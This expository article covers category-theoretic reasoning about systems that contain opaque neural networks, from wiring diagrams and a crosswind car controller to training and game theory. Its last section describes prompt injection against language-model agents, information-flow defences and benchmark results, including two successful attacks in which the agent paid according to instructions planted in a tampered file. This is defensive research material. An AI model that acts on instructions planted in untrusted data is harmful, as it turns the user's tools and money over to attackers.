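# Category-theoretic guarantees and opaque learned components of AI systems

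## What does a compositional model say about a system, and what does it leave open?

Category theory is the branch of mathematics that studies how functions, processes or machines combine into larger ones, and which of their features survive the combination. Researchers in applied category theory use it to model circuits, databases, control systems and software as boxes with wires between them. Such a description is called a compositional model, and it is meant to let people reason about the whole from its parts.

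Many AI systems have a trained neural network as one of the boxes. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets by repeatedly correcting them against data. Engineers can usually reason about the surrounding boxes from their equations or code, but they usually have no proof of what the network will do. This leaves open which conclusions about the whole system still hold with such a network inside, and what someone would have to prove about the network to recover the others.

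### Components, interfaces and wiring diagrams

People who model systems do not agree on what a system is, and Libkind and Myers (2025), in *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*, see no need for them to. A system can be a set of differential equations, a circuit diagram or a Markov process. The word implies only that somebody has composed a whole out of parts. Each part is a component, or box, which the rest of the system can access only through its inputs and outputs. The types of those inputs and outputs make up its interface. A thermostat, for instance, takes a temperature as input and outputs an on/off signal. The boiler receives only that signal, however the thermostat produces it.

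A wiring diagram specifies which outputs feed which inputs. It is a separate object from the boxes, and an engineer can draw it before anyone has built them. Filling each slot in the diagram with a box produces a composite system, which has its own interface and can serve as a box in a larger diagram.

A compositionality theorem, as Libkind and Myers use the term, is any result that derives facts about the composite from facts about its components and the diagram. They add that a complete derivation is not always possible. *Seven Sketches in Compositionality* (Fong and Spivak, 2018), an introductory textbook, opens with a small example where it fails. A system is any way of connecting three points, P, Q and R. Connections are transitive, so if P connects to Q and Q to R, then P connects to R. An observer records only whether P connects to R. The answer is no for a system that links only P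 and Q, and no for one that links only Q and R, but yes when the two are combined. Two systems with no links at all also give two noes, but their combination gives a third, so the answers for the components do not determine the answer for the composite. The observer did not record the links to Q, which affect the result of combining the systems. Fong and Spivak call such surprises generative effects, and much of category theory consists of keeping track of which observations avoid them.

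### Categories, functors and parts side by side

A category consists of objects, morphisms (arrows from one object to another), and a rule for composing arrows that meet end to end. Every object has an arrow to itself that does nothing. The rule must also give the same result for a chain of chains as for the one long chain, as Fong and Spivak put it. For a modeller, the objects are typically the kinds of value that a wire can carry, and the morphisms are the boxes. "First f, then g" is written g ∘ f.

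A functor translates one category into another, sending objects to objects and morphisms to morphisms. It satisfies F(g ∘ f) = F(g) ∘ F(f), which means that translating a chain of morphisms gives the same result as translating each morphism and then composing the results. For example, a functor from a category whose morphisms are diagrams to one whose morphisms are functions assigns a set of values to every wire and a function to every box. The equation then determines the function for the whole diagram. The same diagram admits many such functors, one for each way of filling the boxes. If one box is an unexamined network and the functions in all the others are known, the result is a formula for the whole system in which the network's function is an unknown.

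Chains alone cannot describe two boxes that run at the same time, so we need a monoidal category, which has an additional operation ⊗ for putting two objects or two morphisms side by side. Fong's doctoral thesis, *The Algebra of Open and Interconnected Systems* (2016), gives the standard definition, in which ⊗ is a functor, a unit object I stands for "no wire", and regrouping three parallel items changes nothing beyond a reversible relabelling. Because ⊗ is a functor, a drawing with two rows of boxes has a single meaning. Composing along each row and then stacking the rows gives the same result as stacking each column and then composing the columns.

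Translations between monoidal categories often preserve parallel composition less strictly than sequential composition. The thesis defines a lax monoidal functor as a functor equipped with a map F(A) ⊠ F(B) → F(A ⊗ B), where ⊠ is the side-by-side operation of the target category. The map turns separate descriptions of two things into a description of the pair, and it need not have an inverse. Suppose that F replaces each wire by the possible sets of values on it, and that each of two wires can carry 0 or 1. Pairing the two sets gives four combinations. If the wires always carry equal values, only two of the four occur, but separate descriptions of the wires don't contain that information. In one of the two main traditions that Libkind and Myers review, a compositionality theorem takes the form of a lax functor of this kind.

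### Moore machines, lenses and a cascade

Most systems of practical interest have a memory. The simplest model of one is the Moore machine, which has a set S of states, a set A of inputs, a set O of outputs, and two maps:

update: S × A → S

view: S → O

The update map takes the current state and an input and returns the next state. The view map turns a state into an output. Since the output depends on the state alone, an input can affect it only from the next time step onward. Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, also let the update map return a set of possible next states, or a probability distribution over them. For continuous time, Topos Institute's *Symbolic presentations of dynamical systems* (2023) uses the same two maps, except that the update map returns a rate of change instead of the next state.

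A lens is also a pair of maps, one forward and one backward. Between an inner interface with inputs A₁ and outputs O₁ and an outer interface with inputs A₂ and outputs O₂, it consists of

forward: O₁ → O₂

backward: O₁ × A₂ → A₁

This definition covers both machines and wiring, an observation that Capucci and Myers build on and credit to Spivak, Vasilakopoulou and collaborators. A Moore machine is a lens whose inner inputs and outputs are both the state set S, with view as its forward map and update as its backward map. A wiring diagram is a lens whose forward map selects which of the boxes' outputs go to the outside world. Its backward map determines each box's input from the boxes' current outputs and the input from outside.

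We wire up a machine by composing the two lenses. The new view sends a state x to forward(view(x)). The new update sends x and an outside input a to update(x, backward(view(x), a)). That is, the wiring turns the boxes' current outputs and the outside input into inputs for the boxes, and the boxes then take one step.

Capucci and Myers write this out for a two-box diagram called a cascade. The first box receives a and emits a pair (o₁, m). The second receives m and also a, and emits o₂. The outside world supplies a and receives o₁ and o₂, while m stays internal. As a lens:

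forward: ((o₁, m), o₂) ↦ (o₁, o₂)

backward: (((o₁, m), o₂), a) ↦ (a, (m, a))

Placing two machines with states x₁ and x₂ side by side and composing them with this lens gives a joint update that sends (x₁, x₂) and a to the pair (update₁(x₁, a), update₂(x₂, (m, a))), where m is the second half of view₁(x₁).

A numerical example shows the timing. The first box is a wind whose state is its speed. It adds each input to the speed and emits the speed on both wires. The second box is a raft whose state is its position. It adds m to the position and ignores a. If both states start at 0 and the input is 1 for three ticks, the wind speed runs 1, 2, 3 and the raft's position runs 0, 1, 3. The raft is always one tick behind because the wind box emits its old speed while it computes the new one. If the raft moved with the new speed, its position would run 1, 3, 6. To get that behaviour, a modeller has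 to put wind and raft into a single update map.

The cascade formula does not depend on what update₁ and update₂ compute, and the wiring lens acts on every pair of machines with matching interfaces. This makes the method general but also limits it.

### A car in a crosswind

A small standard example in verification research is a vehicle that a short program steers through a variable crosswind. *The use of a formal simulator to verify a simple real time control program* (Boyer, Green and Moore, 1990) gives a mechanically produced proof that the vehicle never gets more than three units off course. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) replaces the program with a neural network and adds a noisy sensor to the vehicle.

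The car travels along a straight road, and the model covers only the car's sideways motion. The model's state consists of the wind speed w, the car's position p relative to the middle of the road, the car's own sideways velocity v, and the latest sensor reading s. At each step the environment supplies a shift d in the wind and an error e in the sensor, and the state changes as follows.

| Quantity | Value after one step |
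|---|---|
| Wind speed | w′ = w + d |
| Position | p′ = p + v + w′ |
| Sensor reading | s′ = p′ + e |
| Velocity | v′ = v + f(s′, s) |

Here f is the network, which takes the current and previous sensor readings and returns a change in velocity. The shift d lies between −1 and 1, and the error e between −0.25 and 0.25. The car starts at rest in the middle of the road with no wind, so all four state values begin at 0. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) gives the road a width of 6 in its account of the same example, so the car is on the road as long as p lies between −3 and 3.

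The whole car is a Moore machine with state (w, p, v, s), input (d, e) and view p. As in the second raft, the position rule uses the new wind w′, so wind and position share one update map. The network has no memory and its output takes effect within the same step, so it is a plain function, not a Moore machine. It is one box in the drawing of the update map, among boxes that only add.

The model is cruder than a real car, and the 2026 paper acknowledges that continuous equations would describe the motion better. The control problem is still not trivial, because only changes in the wind are bounded, so the wind can reach any speed if it keeps shifting the same way. The network also receives only two imprecise positions, without the wind speed or the car's velocity. The question is whether the car will stay on the road at every future step, for every permitted sequence of shifts and errors.

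### Learned, opaque, unverified

The worry about putting a network in charge of the steering conflates three properties that need not occur together. A component is learned if a training procedure, rather than a programmer, set its numbers. It is opaque if its parts have no meaning that one could reason with. It is unverified with respect to a particular property if nobody has proved that it has that property.

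A hand-written controller can be flawed even when its code is clear. Imandra, a company that makes an automated reasoning system of the same name, has reproduced the 1990 result in a version where all quantities are whole numbers and the controller receives only the signs of the current and previous positions. The system proves that the vehicle stays within three units of its course. When the company substitutes a deliberately flawed controller that is just as short and readable, the system finds a counterexample in which three gusts of +1 occur in a row. Both controllers were unverified before the proof attempt, although neither is learned or opaque.

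A controller f(s′, s) = a·s′ + b·s, with a and b fitted to recordings of a good driver, is learned but not opaque, since a is the strength of its response to the current reading. A large network with random weights is opaque even though nobody has trained it. A trained network is both learned and opaque, but it may still be verified, because proving which outputs go with which inputs does not require interpreting the weights.

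Opacity is the property that matters most for compositional reasoning. Daggitt and colleagues divide a system like the car into a model of the world, the conventional software around the network, and the network itself. The first two contain symbols for distance and velocity, and a person can take them apart and reason about each piece. The network stores what it has learned as numerical values and, in their phrase, "admits no semantically meaningful decomposition". It is opaque in this sense even though anyone with the file can read every weight.

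The network has parts in the mathematical sense. Each layer is a function and the network is their composite, so it is a chain of morphisms. The wire from the sensor to the network carries a position in units of length, but the wire from the first layer to the second carries a list of numbers for which nobody has a specification. There is therefore nothing to state about the first layer that would help with a proof about the second.

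The quoted phrase may be too strong as a claim about all present and future networks, since someone might find an interpretation of those inner wires exact enough to support proofs. The argument needs only the weaker claim that, until someone does, the network has to enter the model as one box. Daggitt and colleagues accept this as a limitation of their method, and report that they know of no practical verification task of this kind that requires reasoning about the inside of the network. They conjecture that if one did, the network could be separated into sub-networks with their own specifications.

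### Structural and behavioural guarantees

When the model treats the network as one box, it specifies only that f is a function from two numbers to one. Some statements about the car are true for every f of that type. For example, the car is always a Moore machine with input (d, e) and output p, and each state and input determine exactly one next state. A structural guarantee is a statement about the whole system that is true for every component with the right interface. A compiler's type checker works similarly, since it rejects a program that adds a number to a word without checking which number or word it is.

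Fitting the interface does not guarantee that the car stays on the road. Suppose the first gust is d = 1 and the sensor reads 0.2 too high. Then the wind speed is 1, the position is 1, the reading is 1.2, and the velocity is f(1.2, 0). At the next step the wind speed can be anything from 0 to 2, so the car's position will be between 1 + f(1.2, 0) and 3 + f(1.2, 0). The car is certain to be on the road only if f(1.2, 0) lies between −4 and 0. A network that returns 0.1 for those two readings still fits the interface, but another gust of +1 puts the car at 3.1, which is off the road.

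A behavioural guarantee holds only if the components behave in certain ways. A structural guarantee has the form "for every network f, Φ holds of the system containing f", where Φ is the desired property of the whole system, here that the car never leaves the road. A behavioural guarantee has the form "for every f that satisfies ψ, Φ holds of the system containing f", where ψ is a condition on the network. It applies to a particular network only once someone has shown that the network satisfies ψ. Often ψ is a contract, which consists of an assumption about the component's inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. Daggitt and colleagues state such a contract for the car and prove that it suffices.

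Whether a guarantee is structural or behavioural depends on the interface. A limit on how sharply the car can change its velocity is behavioural if the output type of f is "any number", but structural if the type is "a number between −4 and 4". In the second case, someone has to make sure that the box really has that type.

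## Which guarantees hold whatever network is placed in the box?

Some useful conclusions follow from the type of the car's network alone, so they hold whether the network is well trained or has random weights.

### Wiring and grouping

If the types in a wiring diagram match, filling its slots always produces a system. One standard way to state this, which Libkind and Myers review, uses an operad: a collection of interfaces and wiring diagrams, with a rule for inserting one diagram into another. An algebra for the operad assigns to each interface I the set S(I) of all systems that have it. To each diagram w that joins interfaces I₁, …, Iₙ into an outer interface J, it assigns a function

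S(w): S(I₁) × … × S(Iₙ) → S(J)

Composition is a function, so it gives a composite for every choice of boxes without anyone having to inspect them.

A plain function's output cannot always be connected straight back to its input. With g(x) = x + 1, for example, the wire would have to carry a number one greater than itself. Moore machines avoid this problem because they can emit a value before they receive anything. One of Capucci and Myers's examples is a feedback diagram that works for every Moore machine with the right interface. The car also contains a loop, from position through sensor and network to velocity and back to position. It causes no trouble because the velocity that the network sets at one step changes the position only at the next.

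Grouping the boxes differently doesn't change the overall system either. *Algebras of Open Dynamical Systems on the Operad of Wiring Diagrams* (Vagner, Spivak and Lerman, 2014) uses the example of water tanks connected by pipes. An engineer can wire up all the tanks at once, or first combine a few into a subsystem and then connect that to the rest. Both give the same differential equations. Likewise, a team could package the car's sensor and network as one steering unit. But regrouping only draws a new boundary around existing boxes. The raft's course changed in the earlier example because merging the wind and the raft into a single update map replaced the boxes themselves.

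Every wiring also preserves some narrower classes of system. Vagner and colleagues give one algebra for general systems of differential equations and another for linear ones, so a system made of linear boxes is always linear. Putting a nonlinear network in one of the boxes usually makes the whole system nonlinear, and engineers can then no longer use the exact methods for linear systems.

### Exchanging equal components

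A functorial model represents a network only by the function it computes, so two networks that compute the same function are interchangeable, however different their weights. Any theorem about the system with one network also holds with the other. For example, a network that computes max(x, 0) − max(−x, 0) always returns x, so in exact arithmetic an engineer can replace it with a plain wire.

The two functions have to agree on every input that can occur, and agreement on a set of test cases does not establish that. Close agreement is not enough either. With no wind, a network that always returns 0 keeps the car in the middle of the road forever, but one that always returns 0.01 adds that amount to the sideways velocity at every step, and after 26 steps the car is at 3.25, off the road.

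Equations between different routes through a diagram are not guaranteed for arbitrary networks. *Compositional Deep Learning* (2019), a thesis, describes a collection of networks as a graph whose points are types of data and whose arrows are networks. Any networks of the right types give a functor on the paths through the graph, and training never changes the types. One example is CycleGAN, in which one network turns pictures of horses into pictures of zebras and another does the reverse. Its designers want the round trip to return the original picture, but two arbitrary networks will not do that. The thesis therefore leaves this equation out of its definition of an architecture and instead penalizes the networks during training when the round trip alters a picture. The equation is then a goal of training, and someone has to check how well the trained networks satisfy it.

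### Training a composite network

A network is itself a composite of layers, so one can ask whether training respects composition. Fong, Spivak and Tuyéras (2017), in *Backprop as Functor*, prove that it does for gradient descent, the standard procedure that shifts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. They define a learner from A to B as a set P of possible parameter values together with three maps:

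implementation I: P × A → B

update U: P × A × B → P

request r: P × A × B → A

The implementation is the network, whose output depends on its weights p and its input a. The update takes the current weights and a training example (an input and a desired output) and returns new weights. The request takes the same data and returns an alternative input, which the preceding learner uses as its desired output.

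Without requests, learners would not compose. Suppose that a second learner follows the first and has parameters q, implementation J, update V and request s. A training example for the two together consists of an input a and a final output c. The second learner can train on the pair (I(p, a), c), but the example contains no desired output for the first. The second learner's request supplies one, b′ = s(q, I(p, a), c). The composite learner then has parameters (p, q) and the maps

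implementation: J(q, I(p, a))

update: (U(p, a, b′), V(q, I(p, a), c))

request: r(p, a, b′)

For example, suppose the first learner multiplies its input by the weight p = 2 and the second by the weight q = 3. The input is 1, the desired output is 5, the step size is 0.1, and the error is half the squared difference. The first learner emits 2 and the second emits 6, which is 1 too high, so gradient descent lowers q by 0.1 × 2 × 1, to 2.8. With this error function, the request equals the second learner's input minus the derivative of the error with respect to that input, which is 2 − 3 × 1 = −1. The first learner therefore trains on the input 1 and the desired output −1. Its output is 3 too high, so gradient descent lowers p by 0.1 × 1 × 3, to 1.7. Differentiating the error of the whole formula p·q·a instead gives slopes of 3 for p and 2 for q, so the new weights are the same.

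The two routes agree because of the chain rule. Updating p by gradient descent requires the rate at which the final error changes with the first learner's output. Fong and colleagues define the request so that the first learner's own error gives exactly this rate. In the example, the difference between its output and the request is 3, which is also the slope of the final error at that point.

Their theorem covers all differentiable functions with parameters, connected in series or in parallel. It assumes a fixed step size and an error function with a certain invertible derivative. Cross-entropy, a common error function for classifiers, narrowly fails this condition because its derivative is undefined at 0 and 1. The construction still works as long as the outputs stay strictly between those values.

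The theorem requires the first part to train on the second part's requests, so it does not guarantee that two networks trained by separate teams for separate tasks will work well together. It also does not guarantee that training will improve anything. In the example, the new weights give an output of 4.76, which is closer to 5 than the old output was. With a step size of 1, the new weights would be −1 and 1, and the output would be −1, which is off by 6 instead of 1. In both cases, training the whole gives exactly the same result as composing the trained parts. Fong and colleagues say that an update need not bring the output closer to the desired one, and they do not require training to converge. Even a learner whose update always returns the old weights satisfies their definition.

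Networks that compute the same function are interchangeable once training is over, but not necessarily during it. For example, w·x with w = 2 and 2u·x with u = 1 both double their input. After one training step of size 0.1 on input 1 with desired output 1, the first computes 1.9x and the second 1.6x. Two learners are equal in this theory only if their outputs, updates and requests all match.

The paper mistakenly treats two parametrised functions as the same morphism whenever a differentiable relabelling of the parameters turns one into the other. Under this rule, w·x and 2u·x are the same morphism, but gradient descent turns them into different learners. The composition result still holds if only distance-preserving relabellings are allowed, such as reordering the weights.

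*Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics* (Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto, 2024) extends this kind of description to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards instead of desired outputs. It shows that several major algorithms share the same two-way form. As with gradient descent, having this form does not guarantee that an algorithm will learn a good policy in a particular run.

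### Games between ideal players

Game theory seems a natural tool for systems in which several networks make decisions that affect one another. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategies where no player would gain by changing only their own. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect.

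Equilibria do not compose easily, because a player's best move depends on what everyone else does. In *Compositional Game Theory*, Ghani, Hedges and colleagues (2016) address this by recording more about each part. Their open game has a set of strategies, a play function that turns a strategy and an observation into a move, and a coplay function that passes value back to earlier players. It also has a best-response relation, which specifies the good replies for every possible context. A context consists of an observation x and a function k that assigns a payoff to each possible move. For each strategy, play and coplay form a lens. When one game follows another, the later game's lens converts final payoffs into payoffs for the earlier players.

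Any two open games with matching types compose, and equivalent games are interchangeable. For example, the prisoner's dilemma is equivalent to a game in which one player picks the largest of four numbers, because both have four strategy profiles and one equilibrium. Replacing one with the other preserves the equilibria of the surrounding game but changes the number of players.

For an ordinary player, Ghani and colleagues define a best response as a move that maximises k. A trained network may not choose such a move. A network that always cooperates has the right type, since it turns observations into moves, and the play function correctly gives the result of using it, which is 0 points against a defector. In the equilibrium, however, both players defect. This predicts the network's behaviour only if someone has shown that the network maximises its payoff. *An Introduction to String Diagrams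 for Computer Scientists* (2023) notes that later versions of the theory cover Bayesian games, in which players have private information. These versions still rest on an equilibrium condition.

A weaker premise is that each player comes close to the best payoff. *A Category Theoretic Approach to Compositional Approximation in Game Theory* (Ghani, 2025) proves that if players move simultaneously, replacing each player with one that differs by at most ε changes the whole game by at most ε. When players move in sequence, the difference can grow, but it stays bounded. Someone still has to establish ε for the network, and it has to be small. In a prisoner's dilemma where cooperating always earns exactly 1 point less than defecting, if players may fall short of the best payoff by 1, every combination of moves is an approximate equilibrium and the theory rules out nothing.

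Learners can also be translated directly into games. Hedges (2019), in *From open learners to open games*, constructs a functor that turns parameters into strategies and uses the update map in place of the best response. An equilibrium of the resulting game is a setting of the weights that training leaves unchanged, but that setting may be a bad one. If p = q = 0 in the two one-weight learners above, the output is 0 when it should be 5, but both slopes are also 0, so gradient descent changes neither weight.

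Hedges leaves open whether a network with suitable wiring around it could usefully represent a player who learns. In one encouraging experiment with a model of two competing firms, he replaced each firm's best response with a single step of gradient descent, and the firms quickly reached the market equilibrium. He adds that repeating best responses in games generally does not lead to equilibrium.

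### Why types alone cannot secure behaviour

If one component of a type violates a property, no theorem can guarantee that property for every component of the type. This limits all the theorems above. For example, a learner that never changes its weights is still a learner, so no theorem about all learners can guarantee improvement.

For the car, the network that always returns 0 is enough to answer the question. Suppose the wind shifts by 1 in the same direction at each step, which the model permits.

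| Step | Wind speed | Sideways velocity | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |

The car reaches the edge of the road at the second step and is well off it at the third. The claim that the car stays on the road for every f is therefore false, and category theory cannot prove it. Daggitt and colleagues likewise state that nobody can prove the car safe without reasoning about how its network behaves. Restricting the output to numbers between −4 and 4 does not help, because that range includes 0.

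The wiring does guarantee some facts about behaviour. No wire leads from the network to the wind, so no choice of f can affect the wind speed. Information-flow theorems for language-model agents are more elaborate results of this kind. The wiring also means that the network's first output reaches the position only at the second step, so after one step every car is within 1 unit of the middle.

To get further guarantees, one can impose a condition on the network, change the boxes around it, or narrow its type to exclude bad networks. Architectures that restrict what a network can compute narrow the type. A programmer could even define a type containing only controllers that keep the car on the road, but someone would then have to prove that the network belongs to it.

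### Errors that types do catch

Weak guarantees may still be worth having, because many mistakes occur where parts meet. Daggitt and colleagues give an example from verification. Samuel Teuber and colleagues had earlier used one tool to prove a property of a network and another to prove the safety of the surrounding system, then joined the two proofs by hand. No program checked that the property proved in the first tool was the one the second relied on. Daggitt and colleagues' specification language, Vehicle, generates both versions of the property from a single typed description. The type includes the number of inputs, so a network that expects three readings does not match a car that supplies two.

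Type-checking has also exposed a mistake in the theory of learners. Hedges noticed that an equation in a version of *Backprop as Functor*, stating when two learners have matching updates, did not type-check, and supplied the correct one. However, the paper's confusion of w·x with 2u·x does type-check. So does a program that passes the car's two sensor readings to the network in the wrong order, since both are numbers. A programmer could prevent that mistake by giving the current and previous readings different types.

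## What can be guaranteed about a language-model agent without verifying the model?

A language model is a neural network that takes text and returns text. An agent is a program that sends text to such a model and acts on the replies, for example by reading files, sending emails or paying bills. The program around the model, which developers call a harness, consists of prompts, tools (functions the model can ask the program to run), memory and permissions. The harness corresponds to the wiring, and the model to the opaque box.

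A structural guarantee can limit where a model's answers go and which actions they trigger. The interface alone cannot make those answers true, competent or well-intended, just as it could not keep the car on the road.

### Tracking where data came from

Agents often read text that strangers wrote, such as web pages and incoming emails. In a prompt injection, the model treats instructions in that text as if they came from the user. One defence is to inspect the text for attacks, but attackers can keep looking for wording that the inspection misses. Another is to record where each piece of data came from, so that the harness can refuse to make a payment based on untrusted data, whatever its wording.

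*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) builds the second defence into a small programming language, LLMbda. It extends the lambda calculus, a minimal language of functions, with commands for talking to a model. A program can send a message, receive a reply, clear the conversation, or fork it, which means holding a side conversation and then discarding it. A reply can be code, which the program then runs.

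Every value in LLMbda carries a label. In the simplest version, the label can contain U for untrusted, S for secret, both or neither. A result computed from a secret balance and an untrusted number is marked with both. The conversation also has a label, which collects the marks of every message sent, and each reply inherits it. Once a web page enters a conversation, everything the model writes there afterwards is marked U, including code. A program can keep U off the main conversation by reading the page in a cleared fork, although the answer that comes back is still marked U.

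Labeling only values would miss information that a program reveals by which branch it takes. Suppose a program sends the model a message that x is false and then, only if some secret is true, a second message that x is true. Asking the model for x would then reveal the secret, although neither message contained it. LLMbda therefore also labels the current point in the program with the marks of everything that influenced whether the program reached it. Inside the branch that depends on the secret, this label is S. The program may not write to a public conversation from there, so the run stops with an error.

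Finally, a program can test labels. A payment tool, for instance, can stop the run unless its arguments are free of U.

### What noninterference promises

The main theorem about LLMbda is noninterference, which means that changing data an observer may not see does not change what the observer sees. Public outputs therefore reveal nothing about secrets. The same theorem, applied to trust, guarantees that an attacker who controls the untrusted inputs can influence only results marked U.

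The exact statement of noninterference has to allow for random replies and for runs that never finish. Garby and colleagues represent the model as a function that gives the probability of each possible reply to each conversation. A program then has a probability for each final result, and if these total less than 1, the difference is the probability that it produces no result. If two starting points look the same to the observer, and μ and ν are the resulting probabilities of what the observer sees at the end, noninterference requires a single assignment ω, with total at most 1, such that μ ≤ ω and ν ≤ ω for every result.

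For example, suppose an agent publicly answers "yes" or "no", each with probability 0.5, when a secret has one value. When the secret has the other value, it answers "yes" with probability 0.5, "no" with probability 0.3, and gives no result with probability 0.2. The theorem allows this behaviour because setting ω to 0.5 for each answer covers both cases. It would rule out probabilities of 0.9 for "yes" and 0.1 for "no" in the second case, because ω would then need to be at least 0.9 for "yes" and 0.5 for "no", which add up to more than 1. A secret can therefore affect whether the program finishes, but nothing else that the observer sees.

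That exception is a leak, but the two sets of probabilities can differ by at most the average probability of not finishing, which is 0.1 in the example. An outside program that restarted the agent after every failure could accumulate many small leaks, so Garby and colleagues keep the retry loop inside the language, where the labels still apply.

The proof uses a second way of running programs, which replaces a computation with a dummy value as soon as its label shows that the observer may not see it. The outcome of this second run cannot depend on hidden data, and each visible result is at least as likely as in the original run. The second run's probabilities can therefore serve as ω.

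Garby and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language. The proof covers every program of the calculus, including those that run code written by the model, and every model that fits the description. It uses no functors, but the guarantee is structural in the same sense as the guarantee that the car's network cannot affect the wind. Their Lean development also includes the interpreter that runs the agents, so the guarantee applies to the actual harness as well as to an idealised version.

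The description of the model still assumes that the probabilities of a reply depend only on the text of the current conversation. If a model service remembered earlier conversations, the diagram would be missing a wire for that memory, and a discarded fork could influence later replies.

Strict tracking also blocks some legitimate tasks. Suppose an agent asks the model to sort an untrusted email into one of eight categories and then uses the category as the subject of its reply. The category is marked U, so a cautious email tool would reject it. LLMbda's `endorse` command relabels such a value as trusted. An attacker could still choose among the eight categories (three bits of influence) but could not insert other text. A second theorem shows that endorsing data never exposes secrets, but protection against untrusted data now depends on what the program endorses.

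### The banking tests

To find out whether such an agent can do useful work, Garby and colleagues wrote one called Randori in LLMbda. The model writes a plan as code and tests it on invented data until it runs. The plan accesses the real accounts and files only after that, so outside text cannot influence how the model writes it. The plan may contain endorsements.

The evaluation tested Randori on the banking part of AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, using 16 user tasks with nine attacks on each. Each of the 144 combinations ran three times with each of three models, giving 1,296 attacked runs. The evaluation also ran CaMeL for comparison, a leading earlier defence in which one model plans and a separate model reads untrusted data. CaMeL also tracks labels, and its policy checks can be switched off.

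| System | Model | Tasks completed without attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | 36 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
| CaMeL without policy checks | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL without policy checks | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL with policy checks | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
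| CaMeL with policy checks | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

Randori resisted all but two attacks and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its checks off. Turning the checks on cut CaMeL's score roughly in half. There were only 16 different tasks, so the scores have margins of error of around 20 percentage points, and small differences between them mean little. The table leaves out the attacked CaMeL runs that did not finish.

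The security figures are weaker evidence than they look. In 97 of the 144 combinations, the attack needs an action that would never appear in a plan for the user's task, so planning before reading is enough to defeat it. Even without its checks, CaMeL let through only 5 attacks in 622 completed runs. The benchmark can hardly distinguish these defences, and the theorem is a stronger argument for LLMbda's security. The tests do provide evidence that an agent can work under the theorem's restrictions.

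Both of Randori's failures happened because the user had asked the agent to make a payment following the instructions in a file, the attacker had changed the file, and the plan endorsed its contents. Forbidding endorsement blocks this attack but lowers the number of completed tasks from 36 to 30 with Qwen3.7-plus and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5. To refuse the payment while still allowing endorsement, the agent would have to judge that the file looked suspicious, which it cannot do from labels.

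If a plan contains no endorsements, even a fully compromised model cannot bypass the tools' checks. This guarantee depends on a developer labelling every data source correctly and putting a check on every sensitive tool. The tests simulated the bank account and files inside LLMbda, and Garby and colleagues list better treatment of external tools as future work.

### Types and loops

A harness can also limit how long an agent runs. *λ_A* (Liu, 2026) defines a typed lambda calculus into which an agent's configuration (the settings file that names its model, tools and loop) can be translated. Liu proves that a well-typed agent either returns a value of the declared type or fails at an explicit check. The result covers only models that always give the same reply to the same text. Every model call has the type "string to string", so the types cannot distinguish a correct answer from a wrong one.

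Each loop in λ_A has a maximum number of rounds, and Liu proves that the loop ends if every model call and tool call ends. If the loop reaches the maximum, it returns its current value, whether or not the agent has finished the task. Liu also derives a limit on cost. For example, a loop with a maximum of 20 rounds at one cent each costs at most 20 cents.

The exact limits hold only under two conditions that the types do not enforce. First, each round must start at most one further round. The usual agent loop meets this condition, but if the body of a loop calls the loop twice, setting n to 3 allows seven rounds instead of three. Second, each round must make only one paid call. A typical round consists of a model call and then a tool call, so the limit is too low if both cost money.

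Liu turned the calculus into a program that checks configurations for errors and ran it on 835 public ones from GitHub. It classed 94.1% as structurally incomplete, for example because they gave the agent no tool for ending its loop. An incomplete configuration did not always mean a broken agent, because accompanying Python code often supplied the missing part. Only 54% of the program's warnings were correct when it read just the settings files, compared with 96 to 100% in two samples when it also read the Python code. The survey mainly shows that a settings file often leaves out part of an agent's design, so a guarantee derived from the file alone may not apply to the agent that runs.

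### Explicitly categorical proposals

Unlike LLMbda and λ_A, ArchAgents is intended as category theory. *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence* (de los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib, 2026) proposes it as a framework for comparing agent designs. In this framework, an architecture has a category of permitted wiring patterns, a category of kinds of knowledge and permitted changes to them, and a set of constraints. An agent is a pair of functors that turn the wiring and the knowledge into actual processes and satisfy the constraints. ArchAgents is the category whose objects are architectures and whose morphisms are translations between them.

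Most of this is definition. One proposition is that if two wiring diagrams are equal in one architecture, their translations are equal in the other, which follows almost directly from the definition of a functor. Another is that a theorem's conclusion holds for any agent that has been shown to meet its hypotheses. This is correct, but it is difficult to show that an agent with a neural network meets them. Both propositions are in a section that the paper marks as deprecated.

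An appendix states 17 more theorems without proofs, and the paper's work plan lists proving them as a task. The first is false as stated. The theorem is that if a translation from A to B keeps A's constraints, it turns every agent of A into an agent of B, but B may have an additional constraint that no agent can satisfy.

The framework also fits neural networks poorly. It requires an agent's processes to match the permitted changes in knowledge exactly. In the paper's example, the knowledge is a table that gives the value of each action in each situation, and learning changes one entry. A network that replaces the table uses the same weights for many entries, so training it on one entry usually changes others. The paper acknowledges that networks generally fail the requirement and leaves a looser version to future work.

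*Harness Engineering as Categorical Architecture* (Banu, 2026) applies the framework to harnesses but gives the symbols different meanings. In ArchAgents, "Know" is the category of knowledge and Φ relates it to the wiring. Banu uses "Know" for a collection of certificates and Φ for the assignment of a model to each stage of the work. So theorems about one structure would not automatically hold for the other.

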